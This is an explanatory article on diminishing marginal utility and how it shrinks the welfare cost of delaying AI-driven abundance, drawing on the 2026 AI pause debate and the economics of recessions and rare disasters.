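# Diminishing marginal utility and the welfare cost of delaying AI-driven abundance

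## Abundance, delay and what economists mean by utility

Diminishing marginal utility is the principle that an extra unit of income adds less to a person's well-being the more income that person already has. An extra hundred dollars can allow a poor family to pay its rent, while a millionaire may not notice it. Economists use the principle to compare gains and losses for people with different incomes, or for the same person at different times.

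Diminishing marginal utility matters in deciding how fast to develop artificial intelligence. Some economists and AI developers think that advanced AI could make people many times richer. Slowing its development would postpone that wealth, and even a one-year delay could forgo an enormous amount of output. The loss of welfare (well-being, added up over people) could be far smaller, because most of the postponed income would go to people who were already well off by then. How much smaller depends on how steeply marginal utility falls as income rises, and on whether utility has an upper limit.

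### The dispute over slowing AI

In June 2026 Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, argued against pausing AI in terms of economic growth. He calculated that if US income per person grew by 2.1 percent in one year instead of the usual 2 percent, and growth then returned to normal, the country would stay slightly richer for good, and the small yearly gains would add up to roughly a trillion dollars. Krier wrote that talk of pausing AI made him think of the cumulative value that would be lost, the absolute poverty that would persist and the needless deaths from delayed medicine. He allowed that some version of a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but thought the evidentiary bar should be "pretty high". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, goes further and likens pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have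 threatened progress in most other technologies.

Calls to slow down had been growing. Early that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), the AI company Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, frontier development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent the time on safety. The pacing he proposed would stop short of halting training. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to create a world of abundance, so he and Krier largely agree about its potential benefits.

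The cost of delay could mean the cost of six weeks or of a decade, because the proposed delays vary so much in length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but still asked for a slower pace. The Argentine newspaper La Nación, in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, reported that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wanted a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement. A day after Amodei's second essay, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown.

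The unit of that cost is less obvious. Krier's list mixes money, poverty and deaths. Krier borrowed the trillion-dollar estimate, which Clancy explains in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* as the price of a fund that would compensate people for the missing progress. Adding up dollars in this way gives the same weight to a dollar for a farm labourer today and a dollar for that labourer's rich grandchild. Anyone who thinks the labourer's dollar does more good needs another unit.

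### From output to utility

Welfare calculations start from consumption, which is the goods and services people use in a year, valued in money and adjusted for prices. Consumption is only part of output, which is everything an economy produces in a year and is measured by GDP. Much of the rest goes into investment and government. Output can grow faster than consumption, since a country that puts its resources into power stations and data centres may record fast-growing output for years before anybody eats better or lives in a larger flat.

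Utility, written u(c), is a number that represents how good a year is for a person who consumes c. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption; in calculus, it is the slope of u(c), written u′(c). Marginal utility diminishes where the curve flattens as consumption rises. Economists can't measure utility directly, so they choose a shape for the curve and then look for evidence about its steepness in what people do or in what they judge to be fair.

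Economists assess a society's welfare by imagining a social planner who adds up everyone's utility and picks the policy with the highest total. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used such a planner to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. The planner gives a dollar more weight in a poor household than in a rich one because the poor household gets more utility from it, not out of any special concern for equality. A future with more people also scores higher, even if none of them is better off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that delay wastes an astronomical number of possible lives relies on this feature.

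### The constant-elasticity formula

Most of the models that weigh AI's benefits against its dangers use one family of utility curves:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η), for η other than 1

u(c) = ū + ln c, for η = 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ū ("u-bar") is a constant. η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. This family of curves has constant elasticity because η is the same at every income. Economists more often call it CRRA utility, for constant relative risk aversion, because η also determines how strongly a person dislikes gambles over income.

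The slope of the curve is c^(−η), and that gives a simple rule. If one person is k times as rich as another, an extra dollar brings the richer person k^(−η) times as much utility. For people twice and ten times as rich as some starting point, the rule gives:

| η | Utility of an extra dollar at twice the income | At ten times the income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | the same |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
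| 2 | 1/4 | 1/100 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/1,000 |

With η = 0, utility rises in a straight line with consumption, so losing a trillion dollars of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount no matter who bears the loss. With η = 2, a person ten times as rich as another would need about a hundred dollars to gain as much welfare as the poorer person gains from one dollar.

The same values of η have different implications for large increases in income, such as those from AI-driven abundance. At η = 1 (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, so going from $40,000 a year to $80,000 is worth as much as going from $4 million to $8 million. At η = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so all the later doublings together never add more than the first. At η = 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

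Jones concentrates on values of 1 and above, as a large literature in macroeconomics does. The choice of value matters because the potential gains in consumption are so large. At 10 percent growth a year, the rate he uses for a very successful AI, consumption multiplies by about 55 in forty years. By comparison, American income per person has risen roughly 18-fold since 1870.

The constant ū cancels out of comparisons between incomes, but it affects comparisons between life and death. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero, an arbitrary choice of scale, so being alive is better than being dead only if its utility is positive. For η greater than 1, the term c^(1−η)/(1−η) is always negative, so without a positive ū everyone would be better off dead at any income. This term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it, whereas log utility has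 no upper limit.

### Counting the future

A planner who adds up utility over many years must decide whether later years count for less. Pure time preference, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future utility merely because it comes later. At a ρ of 1 percent, a year of life fifty years from now carries about 61 percent of the weight of the same year today, and one a century away about 37 percent. For N people who each consume the same amount c for ever, the total comes to

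N × u(c) / ρ

so at 1 percent the whole endless future is worth a hundred times the present year, and at 2 percent only fifty times.

Economists also discount future money because people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will do less for them. This effect is easy to confuse with ρ, but the curve u(c) already contains it through η. A planner with ρ equal to zero cares about a person born in 2150 as much as one born in 1990, but would still value a dollar in 2150 much less than a dollar today if people are ten times as rich by then.

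### The value of a year of life

To compare lost consumption with lost lives, economists need to know how much a year of life is worth in consumption. Jones defines the value of a life-year as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The top of the fraction is the utility of being alive for a year and consuming c. Dividing by marginal utility converts this utility into money, and dividing again by c converts the money into years of the person's own consumption.

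He takes the size of v from research on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, often estimated from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If each of 10,000 workers would give up $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and Jones uses the same figure for an American aged 40. Spread over 40 remaining years, it comes to about $250,000 a year. He puts US consumption per person at around $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6, meaning that a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

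A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because marginal utility diminishes. Multiplying consumption by marginal utility values every unit as if it were the last and least important one, while u(c) includes the greater utility of the first units, such as basic food and shelter.

The v of 6 is a rough estimate and may well be too low. Jones weights every remaining year equally. If the 40-year-old discounted later years at 3 percent, the same $10 million would imply about $430,000 a year and a v of nearly 11. Clancy cites a US Department of Health and Human Services range of $282,000 to $1.5 million for a year of life, which would put v between 7 and 37 using Jones's consumption figure. All such estimates also come from choices about small risks and are least reliable for large ones.

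Fixing v at 6 also fixes ū. If present consumption is set to 1, ū must be 6 for log utility, 7 for η = 2 and 6.5 for η = 3. All three curves then give the same value for a year of life today, but their values diverge as people get richer. If consumption doubles, a year of life is worth 6.7 years of the new, higher consumption under log utility, 13 years when η is 2 and 25.5 when η is 3. With a higher η, extra consumption adds less to rich people's utility, so they would give up more of it for another year of life.

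Setting present consumption to 1 also makes marginal utility at today's income equal 1 for every value of η, so a small change in utility is equivalent to a small change in years of present consumption. Forgone income and lost years of life can therefore be added together.

### Delay, permanent loss and never

Postponing abundance is different from losing it, but the word "pause" can refer to either. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots the value of humanity's situation at each moment as a curve over time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing course is the area between the old curve and the new one.

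In a simple model, people live at today's standard until abundance arrives, then jump to a higher one. The welfare lost to a delay is the difference in yearly utility between the two standards, multiplied by the length of the delay in years. If abundance arrives in a permanently poorer form, the yearly loss may be small, but it continues for as long as there are people. If abundance never arrives, the full difference is lost every year for the same period. Diminishing marginal utility reduces the yearly loss in each case but not how long it lasts, which is why the total loss from a delay of a year or two can be small when a permanent loss is large.

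Krier's trillion dollars comes from a permanent gain in the level of income. If income grows by 2 percent a year forever, missing out on such a gain is equivalent to a delay, and being 0.1 percent poorer forever is the same as running about eighteen days behind schedule. This equivalence no longer holds once growth jumps or levels off.

Calculations of the welfare cost of delay assume that the same abundance arrives, only later. Several people in the dispute would reject this assumption. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, which would leave the United States and its allies with a different future. Supporters of slowing down think that the extra time improves the outcome by making it less likely that things go wrong and abundance never comes.

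The cost of even a pure delay depends on when humanity ends. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows that the usual argument for faster progress depends on whether progress also brings that end forward. If the end comes on a fixed date, a year's delay replaces one year of abundance with one more year at the present standard of living. If the delay also postpones the end by a year, humanity keeps every year of abundance and gains an extra year at the present standard, although a positive ρ counts against the delay because everything good then comes later.

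Delaying abundance mostly doesn't postpone the deaths of people now alive, so they have less time to enjoy it. With a one-year delay, someone who would have had thirty years of abundance gets twenty-nine, and someone who dies during that year gets none. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

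## What a year of delay costs in output and in welfare

Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much of AI's benefit people would lose per unit of time if frontier training stopped or slowed sharply, and had seen no great analysis of this. The answer depends greatly on whether the loss is measured in output or in welfare. If AI would make people a hundred times richer, a year's delay loses output worth 99 times a year's present consumption, but the welfare loss is equivalent to only about one year's present consumption if η is 2. Unless attributed to a source, these figures and those below are original calculations from the constant-elasticity formula.

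### One leap, a year late

In the simple model of a single jump to abundance, suppose that everyone now consumes the same amount. Call that amount 1, and call consumption after the jump X, the leap factor. A year's delay costs each person X − 1 in output. The loss in utility is u(X) − u(1), in which the constant ū cancels out:

u(X) − u(1) = (1 − X^(1−η)) / (η − 1), for η other than 1

u(X) − u(1) = ln X, for η = 1

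Because marginal utility at today's consumption equals 1, the result is already in years of present consumption. With η = 2, for example, utility is ū − 1/c. A hundredfold rise in consumption would bring it to ū − 0.01, while a year without that rise leaves it at ū − 1. A year of delay therefore lowers utility by 0.99, or just under one year of present consumption.

| Loss from a year's delay, in years of present consumption | X = 10 | X = 100 | X without limit |
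|---|---|---|---|
| Output (the same as η = 0) | 9 | 99 | no limit |
| Welfare, η = 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | no limit |
| Welfare, η = 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | no limit |
| Welfare, η = 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Welfare, η = 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Welfare, η = 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

When η is greater than 1, the loss can't exceed 1/(η − 1), however rich AI would make people. At η = 2 this limit is 1, and the first tenfold increase in income accounts for 0.90 of it. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI will multiply incomes by ten or by a thousand would therefore estimate similar losses. Jones (2025) makes the same point in a set of slides, noting that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone.

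With log utility, the loss grows slowly with the size of the leap, and each further tenfold increase adds 2.3 years. When η is below 1, the loss grows quickly with X, and the welfare argument for patience is much weaker.

The loss from a single year can equal 4.6 years of consumption because the figure values all the lost utility at today's marginal utility. A person who actually gave up consumption would feel each further cut more, so at η = 2, the loss of 0.99 years of consumption is about as bad as living on half one's usual consumption for a year.

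The calculation treats the year of delay as a year without any growth, which overstates the loss. Guthmann points out that during a pause people could still fine-tune existing models and build new companies and working practices around them. The calculation also assumes everyone starts from the same income, so it describes an average person in a rich country much better than a farm labourer in a poor one.

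Published models of the losses from slowing AI mostly measure something narrower than welfare. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and developing stronger models. It values each month's service to customers by its square root, which corresponds to η = 0.5. Under one policy, the company does only safety research for the first months, then follows its full-speed development path on a later schedule. Because computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

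In the strictest version of this policy, customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years but only 13 percent of the value of five years' service, because most of that value comes late, when the company has far more computers and better models. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss takes seven and a half months of preparatory safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent. These losses include both service given up to safety research and service that arrives late. They are small for a different reason from the losses in the table. With η at 0.5, marginal value falls slowly, so the much larger service in later years still adds most of the value.

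### The loss in years of life

Dividing the welfare loss by the value of a life-year expresses the loss in years of life. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones estimates, then delaying a hundredfold rise in consumption by a year is as bad for each person as losing about nine months of life at η = 1, two months at η = 2, and one month at η = 3. If utility rose linearly with consumption, the same delay would be as bad as losing sixteen and a half years. Few people would give up sixteen years of life to be a hundred times richer for one year, which is some reason to doubt that utility is linear.

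Across 340 million Americans, two months each adds up to about 56 million years of life, as much as would be lost if 1.4 million people died with forty years left to live. The equivalent number of deaths is about 6.5 million at η = 1 and 700,000 at η = 3. Even at η = 3, a planner would want a good reason to accept a year's delay.

The equivalents in years of life are only as reliable as the assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. If it is worth eleven, the three losses shrink to about five months, one month and two and a half weeks of life, but the losses in years of consumption don't change.

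### Gradual progress and the end of the future

Abundance would presumably build up over years, so a sudden leap is a crude picture. Ord's general treatment of progress shows when the crude picture still gives the right answer. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he derives an approximation for the value of bringing all progress forward, and a delay is its mirror image:

cost of delay ≈ (yearly value at the end − yearly value now) × length of delay

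A delayed history runs through the same stages as the original in the same order, but it has one extra year at the present standard and, if humanity's end date is fixed, lacks the original's final year. The stages in between appear in both histories and cancel out. If living standards climb for fifty years and then level off at a hundred times today's, a year's delay reduces total welfare by u(100) − u(1), the same as for an overnight leap. This loss doesn't depend on whether the future lasts a million years or a billion. Ord notes that the approximation is accurate to within 5 percent for shifts of up to a year, if yearly value changes by less than 5 percent a year.

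He applies no pure time preference. With a positive rate of pure time preference (ρ), a gradual climb makes the loss from delay somewhat smaller, because part of that loss comes late in the climb and is discounted more.

All of this assumes that the date of humanity's end is fixed. Some of the endings Ord lists, such as an asteroid impact or the death of the sun, would come at the same time whatever people do. Progress itself might bring others closer, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow accumulation of bureaucracy and decadence. If it does, speeding up progress is like skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad.

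Diminishing marginal utility makes it more important to know whether delay also postpones the end. If it does, a year's delay adds a year at today's standard, worth 6 years of consumption. If the end date is fixed, delaying a hundredfold leap by a year loses the equivalent of 0.99 years of consumption at η = 2. Without time preference, delay would therefore be better on average if the chance that it postpones the end were above 14 percent. This threshold falls from 43 percent at η = 1 to 8 percent at η = 3, because a higher η makes the gain from the leap smaller relative to the value of a whole year. A planner with a ρ of 1 percent would judge delay less favorably, since an extra year in the very distant future would carry almost no weight.

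The philosopher William MacAskill raises a different problem with Ord's framework, which treats value as something people enjoy year by year. A civilisation might instead gather a fixed stock of resources and turn it into value much later. MacAskill argues that permanently faster progress would then leave total value unchanged. By the same reasoning, a delay would reduce total value only to the extent that resources were wasted in the meantime.

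### Growth that never levels off

Ord's formula gives no definite answer if living standards rise forever, because it requires a final level. Jones compares a world that keeps growing at 2 percent a year with one in which AI raises growth to 10 percent, a rate he chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He says that reaching 10 percent growth in a standard growth model would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

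Suppose a delay postpones the permanent switch from 2 to 10 percent growth by one year. Consumption then grows by 2 percent that year instead of 10. Afterwards both paths grow equally fast, so people on the delayed path remain about 8 percent poorer in every later year than they would have been.

With log utility, being 8 percent poorer costs the same amount of utility at any income: 0.08 years of present consumption for each year that passes. At a ρ of 1 percent, the endless series adds up to

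0.08 / 0.01 = 8

or about 8 years of present consumption, equivalent to sixteen months of life. At η = 2, the utility lost to the same percentage gap is inversely proportional to consumption, so it shrinks by roughly a tenth each year as people get richer. The whole series adds up to only about 0.7 years of present consumption, or six weeks of life. At η = 3 the total is below 0.4.

The contrast with lost output is even greater than for a single leap. After fifty years of fast growth, people would be almost 150 times as rich as today, and in that year alone the 8 percent gap would be worth more than eleven years of present consumption. The output lost each year to the delay keeps growing forever, and the total loss is infinite at any discount rate of 10 percent or less.

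In the example of a single leap, people catch up as soon as abundance arrives, because abundance is a fixed level. With endless growth, the proportional gap in consumption never closes, and under log utility it matters as much when people are a thousand times as rich as it does today. Half of the 8-year loss under log utility comes after about seventy years, when consumption on the faster path has already grown more than a thousandfold. At η = 2, the loss is much smaller, and half of it comes within the first seven years, at incomes that are easier to imagine.

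The result for log utility therefore depends on assumptions about the very distant future:

| Case | Loss at η = 1 | Loss at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Endless growth, ρ = 2% | 4 | 0.65 |
| Endless growth, ρ = 1% | 8 | 0.7 |
| Endless growth, ρ = 0.5% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Endless growth, ρ = 0 | no limit | 0.8 |
| Growth stops at X = 100, ρ = 1% | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Jones's calculations use a total discount rate of 2 percent, which combines time preference with birth and death rates. The choice of rate hardly matters if η is 2, but if η is 1, the welfare cost of delay depends on how much we care about people centuries away and whether they will still be getting richer by 10 percent a year.

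Ord distrusts models in which progress never ends. If people could always move next year's improvements into this year, each generation would borrow from the next indefinitely, which reminds him of a Ponzi scheme. A positive ρ makes the total finite, but in his view it can also hide the problem. If progress does bring humanity's end closer, the remaining argument for hurrying is that society prefers good things sooner, even when it gets fewer of them. His criticism applies most strongly to the log case, where the cost of delay comes mostly from the far end of the curve.

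### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

Krier's trillion-dollar argument against pausing starts from Clancy's April 2026 estimate of the value of a much smaller change, a single year of 2.1 percent growth instead of 2 percent. US income per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1 percent is worth $90 per person, or $30.6 billion in the first year for 340 million Americans. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years, which brings the total to $765 billion.

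Clancy then adds a gain in health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades, and he assumes that 5 percent faster progress would raise that year's gain by 5 percent. Everyone would live 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, longer. At $282,000 for a year of life, those days are worth $1,410 a person and $479 billion for the country. The gains in income and health together come to about $1.2 trillion.

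Health makes up almost two fifths of the total, and Clancy uses the lowest official value for a year of life. Using the highest, $1.5 million, would raise the total to about $3.3 trillion. The income part may overstate the gain in living standards, since it counts all output and not just consumption. Jones puts consumption at around $40,000 a person, so the immediate rise in consumption would be closer to $40 than $90.

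Clancy notes that his estimate keeps the extra income at $90 a year, although 0.1 percent of a growing income would also grow, and that it ignores population change, people not yet born and the discounting of later benefits. He also built an online tool for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), which follows incomes and lifespans over 300 years. He reports that its default settings also produce $1.2 trillion. This agreement gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but both versions assume that the economy stays permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

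Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, made a less favourable assumption when it estimated the benefits of research funding. In its model, each doubling of productivity makes the next idea about five times as hard to discover. Extra research today therefore uses up some of the easier discoveries that later researchers would have made, and the percentage gain in income fades towards zero. Most of the benefit comes in the first hundred years. A fading gain would reduce Clancy's estimate, though his rough version would be less affected because it counts only 25 years.

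Curvature barely affects a gain this small, because marginal utility is almost the same at the beginning of the extra $90 as at the end. At η = 2, the $90 brings as much utility as $89.91 would if marginal utility didn't fall, and at η = 3 as much as $89.87. Over 25 years curvature matters somewhat more, because incomes would grow by 64 percent anyway and an extra dollar would do less good in the later years. Keeping the gain at $90 happens to be exactly right for log utility without time preference, since the growth of the gain and the falling value of each dollar cancel out. At η = 2 the income part would drop from $765 billion to around $600 billion, and at η = 3 to just under $500 billion.

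Who gets the gain could matter more than any of this. Clancy assumes it is shared equally. If all of it went to people ten times as rich as the average, each dollar would add a hundredth as much welfare, at η = 2, as a dollar given to an average person.

Small gains can also be added together. Under the log utility in Open Philanthropy's model, raising a thousand people's incomes by 0.01 percent does about as much good as raising one person's income by 10 percent. Scaling up Clancy's estimate in a similar way gives a value for a full year of ordinary progress. If all American technological progress stopped for a year, growth would fall from 2 percent to zero, twenty times the change he studies, and the loss would be roughly $25 trillion. A halt to frontier training would stop only part of that progress.

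Multiplying up from a small gain overstates the welfare cost of delaying a hundredfold rise in income. Such a rise adds 99 times present income, which is 99,000 times a gain of 0.1 percent. Multiplying the first year's $30.6 billion by 99,000 gives about $3,000 trillion as the cost of a one-year delay. Measured in utility and converted to dollars at today's marginal value, the loss is about $140 trillion at η = 1, $30 trillion at η = 2 and $15 trillion at η = 3. The η = 2 figure is roughly a year of American output, which is far larger than Clancy's figure but about a hundredth of the $3,000 trillion.

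Clancy's method of compensation would not correct the error. For a gain of $90, the compensation and the lost utility are nearly equal in money terms. But to match a hundredfold rise in income, his compensation fund would have to replace all the missing income, $3,000 trillion, whatever the value of η. If η is 2 or more, most of that money would pay for consumption that adds very little to anyone's welfare.

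## Welfare costs of recessions and disasters as a model for the cost of delay

Economists have long measured the welfare loss from a recession, depression or pandemic by asking what share of consumption people would give up every year to avoid it. The loss from delaying abundance by a year can be measured the same way, but the answer changes enormously depending on whether people give up a share of today's consumption or of consumption in a world that is already rich.

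### Pricing an event in consumption

Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, explained the method for a single consumer who lives under one of two policies. If the consumer prefers policy B to policy A, some percentage rise in consumption under A, in every year, would make the two equally good. That percentage is the welfare gain from changing policy. The consumption-equivalent cost of a bad event is the mirror image, the percentage cut k that would be as bad as the event:

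U((1 − k) × consumption without the event) = U(consumption with the event)

Here U is total utility over all years. On this scale, Lucas values ending 10 percent inflation at about 1 percent of income in perpetuity. He also cites a calculation that adopting American tax rates would benefit French households as much as a 20 percent increase in consumption.

One of his examples is abolishing US taxes on income from capital and raising the money in other ways. Economists have calculated that this would eventually lift consumption by 7.5 to 15 percent, but the gain is only 2 to 4 percent after subtracting the consumption given up during the years of high investment needed to get there. The gain from AI-driven abundance would need the same kind of deduction if reaching it first required years of building power stations and chip factories.

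### Ordinary recessions and slow growth

Take a person whose consumption averages 1 but varies by a small random amount with standard deviation σ. A quadratic approximation to the utility curve gives

expected utility ≈ u(1) + ½ u″(1) σ²

where u″ is the slope of marginal utility. For constant-elasticity utility, u″(1) is −η, so the variation lowers utility by ½ησ². Marginal utility at this point is 1, which makes the loss a share of consumption as well:

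cost of fluctuations ≈ ½ησ²

The person loses on balance because losing a dollar in a bad year hurts more than gaining one in a good year helps. Lucas reaches the same formula for an economy that fluctuates around a growing trend. The formula omits the growth rate and the discount rate because people face the same percentage risk every year.

Between 1947 and 2001, American consumption per person deviated from its trend with a σ of 0.032. With log utility the cost is

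½ × 1 × 0.032² ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05 percent of consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $20. At η = 4, the top of the range that Lucas reports from the literature, it is about $80. Even these sums exaggerate what a government could gain, since they assume that it removes every fluctuation. Lucas doubted that monetary and fiscal policy could or should remove more than 30 percent of the variability.

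Slower growth reduces welfare far more than recessions do. In his 1987 book *Models of Business Cycles*, Lucas used log utility and discounted the future at about 5 percent a year. Under these assumptions, people whose consumption grew by 2 percent a year instead of 3 would need 20 percent more consumption in every year to compensate. If growth fell to 1 percent, they would need 45 percent more. The loss is larger because consumption returns to its trend after a recession, but falls further below its old trend every year if growth stays one point lower.

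Extending both calculations to higher values of η shows that they move in opposite directions:

| η | Cost of fluctuations | Cost of growing by 2 percent instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 10% |

A higher η makes the utility curve steeper below present consumption and flatter above it. At η = 1, halving a person's consumption for a year lowers welfare by the equivalent of 0.69 years of consumption, and doubling it raises welfare by the same amount. At η = 3, the loss from halving is 1.5 years and the gain from doubling is less than 0.4. If marginal utility falls fast, recessions therefore matter more and missed growth matters less, although the welfare loss from slow growth is still about 60 times the loss from fluctuations at η = 3.

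### Why the cost of recessions may be higher

Lucas's $20 figure is for an average person whose consumption dips by a few percent. In a real recession most people keep their jobs, but a few lose a great deal and can't fully insure themselves against the loss. The economists Krusell and Smith built a model with realistic levels of unemployment and wealth inequality. Lucas reports that eliminating business cycles in their model is worth only about 0.1 percent of consumption on average, but 4 percent to unemployed people with little wealth. Many households of middling wealth would be worse off. These estimates assume unemployment benefits at roughly current American levels, and Lucas expected much higher costs in a depression like that of the 1930s, before such benefits existed.

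The average cost also rises if recessions do lasting damage to some workers' careers. Storesletten, Telmer and Yaron modelled an economy in which a bad year makes young workers more likely to suffer a setback that lasts most of their working lives. In their results, removing the economy-wide shocks is worth 0.6 percent of consumption at η = 2 and 2.5 percent at η = 4. A research summary in the Economic Dynamics Newsletter supports the premise, citing data on individual earnings in which such risks are persistent and increase significantly in downturns. Lucas accepted that these models mattered but thought they would raise his estimate at most about fivefold.

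Recessions could also slow long-run growth, which would lead to the much larger losses in the right-hand column. Barlevy argues for this in *The Cost of Business Cycles under Endogenous Growth* (2003). In his model, investment in knowledge produces less growth when it comes in bursts than when the same amount is spread evenly over time. Lucas cites gains of up to 7 percent of consumption from this line of work, but warns that they depend on one parameter about which there is little evidence. If Barlevy is right, stopping and restarting AI research might do somewhat more harm than one would expect from the length of the pause alone.

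The prices of shares and bonds suggest even larger costs. American shares have historically returned about 6 percentage points a year more than bonds. The standard model can explain the whole gap as a reward for bearing risk only if η is perhaps 50 or 100. Tallarini used risk aversion that high and found that fluctuations cost 10 percent of consumption. Alvarez and Jermann worked from market prices without choosing a utility curve. They estimated a cost of around 30 percent for all variation about the trend, but only 0.3 percent for cycles lasting eight years or less. So investors appear to demand compensation mostly for slow, long-lasting risks. Lucas was sceptical of this approach because nobody has found such extreme caution in the insurance people buy or the wages they demand for jobs with uncertain earnings.

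### Rare disasters

The risk of wars and depressions could explain the high return on shares without such extreme risk aversion. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, Barro (2009) added occasional economic collapses to a model with a representative consumer. In this model, risk aversion of only 3 to 4 is enough to match the returns on shares and safe assets. He estimates that society would give up around 20 percent of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters, and about 1.5 percent to eliminate ordinary fluctuations.

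A rough calculation shows where a figure as large as 20 percent can come from. Suppose that each year brings a 2 percent chance of losing 30 percent of consumption for good. For someone with risk aversion of 4, this gamble is as bad as a certain loss of

1 − (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.7^(−3))^(−1/3) ≈ 1.25 percent

of consumption. About half of that is the average loss, and the rest is dislike of the risk. Since the losses are permanent and the danger returns every year, living with it is like growing 1.25 percentage points more slowly for ever. With a discount rate of 5 percent and log utility over time, the total cost is 22 percent of consumption. Permanent ordinary shocks of 2 percent a year would cost 1.6 percent by the same method, far more than Lucas's temporary ones.

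Disasters have a large welfare cost in this calculation because their losses are treated as permanent, like those from slower growth. The cost falls sharply if countries recover. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* examined consumption in 24 countries over more than a century and found that roughly half of the drop in a disaster is later reversed. Cutting the permanent loss in the example from 30 to 15 percent reduces its welfare cost from 22 to 8 percent, plus some further cost for the years before the recovery. Barro's estimate of 20 percent is therefore probably too high.

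### Dislike of risk and reluctance to wait

In the constant-elasticity formula, η sets both how much people dislike gambles and how reluctant they are to have less consumption in one year and more in another. The formula therefore can't describe someone who is terrified of losing half their income but quite happy to save hard now for a richer retirement.

Financial markets strain the formula for this reason. In a steadily growing economy it implies that the return on saving is

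r = ρ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of consumption. People who expect to be richer later need a reward for saving, and the reward has to be bigger when η is higher. Lucas puts growth at about 2 percent and the after-tax return on capital at about 5 percent, so η can't exceed 2.5 unless ρ is negative. Explaining the returns on shares takes a much higher number.

Epstein and Zin proposed preferences with a separate number for each attitude. Call risk aversion α, and keep η for reluctance to shift consumption over time. A person first converts the uncertain future welfare V into the certain amount m that would be just as good, then combines it with present consumption c:

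m = (E[V^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α))

welfare now = ((1 − β) c^(1−η) + β m^(1−η))^(1/(1−η))

E is the average over possible outcomes, and β is the weight on the future. When α equals η, these preferences rank choices the same way the ordinary formula does.

Barro separates α from η because he wants α to be 3 or 4 and η to be below 1. Economists usually express the second condition as an elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/η, greater than 1. In his model, greater uncertainty then lowers share prices relative to dividends, and better growth prospects raise them, as one would expect. If α and η were both 4, greater uncertainty would make people so eager to save that they would bid share prices up.

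The distinction between risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption over time matters for AI because a delay of known length involves no gamble. Barro's risk aversion of 4 is therefore not evidence that delay has a small welfare cost. The relevant number is his value for shifting consumption over time, which puts η below 1 and so implies a very large welfare cost. It remains open whether one person's willingness to save should also determine how consumption is weighed between different people.

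### Several catastrophes at once

Supporters of slowing AI usually present delay as a sacrifice made to avoid a catastrophe. Society might also make sacrifices to avoid other catastrophes, and Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that it is a mistake to judge each one separately. In their simplest example, people consume 1 today and 1 at a later date, with η = 2 and no discounting. To prevent a catastrophe that would halve consumption at the later date, they would give up as much as 33 percent of consumption at both dates.

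If a second, identical catastrophe is coming, people would pay 40 percent to prevent one of them, because those who will be poor anyway suffer more from another loss. But they would pay only 60 percent to prevent both, not 80. If preventing each one costs 35 percent, both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but people do best by preventing only one, because the first payment makes the second more painful.

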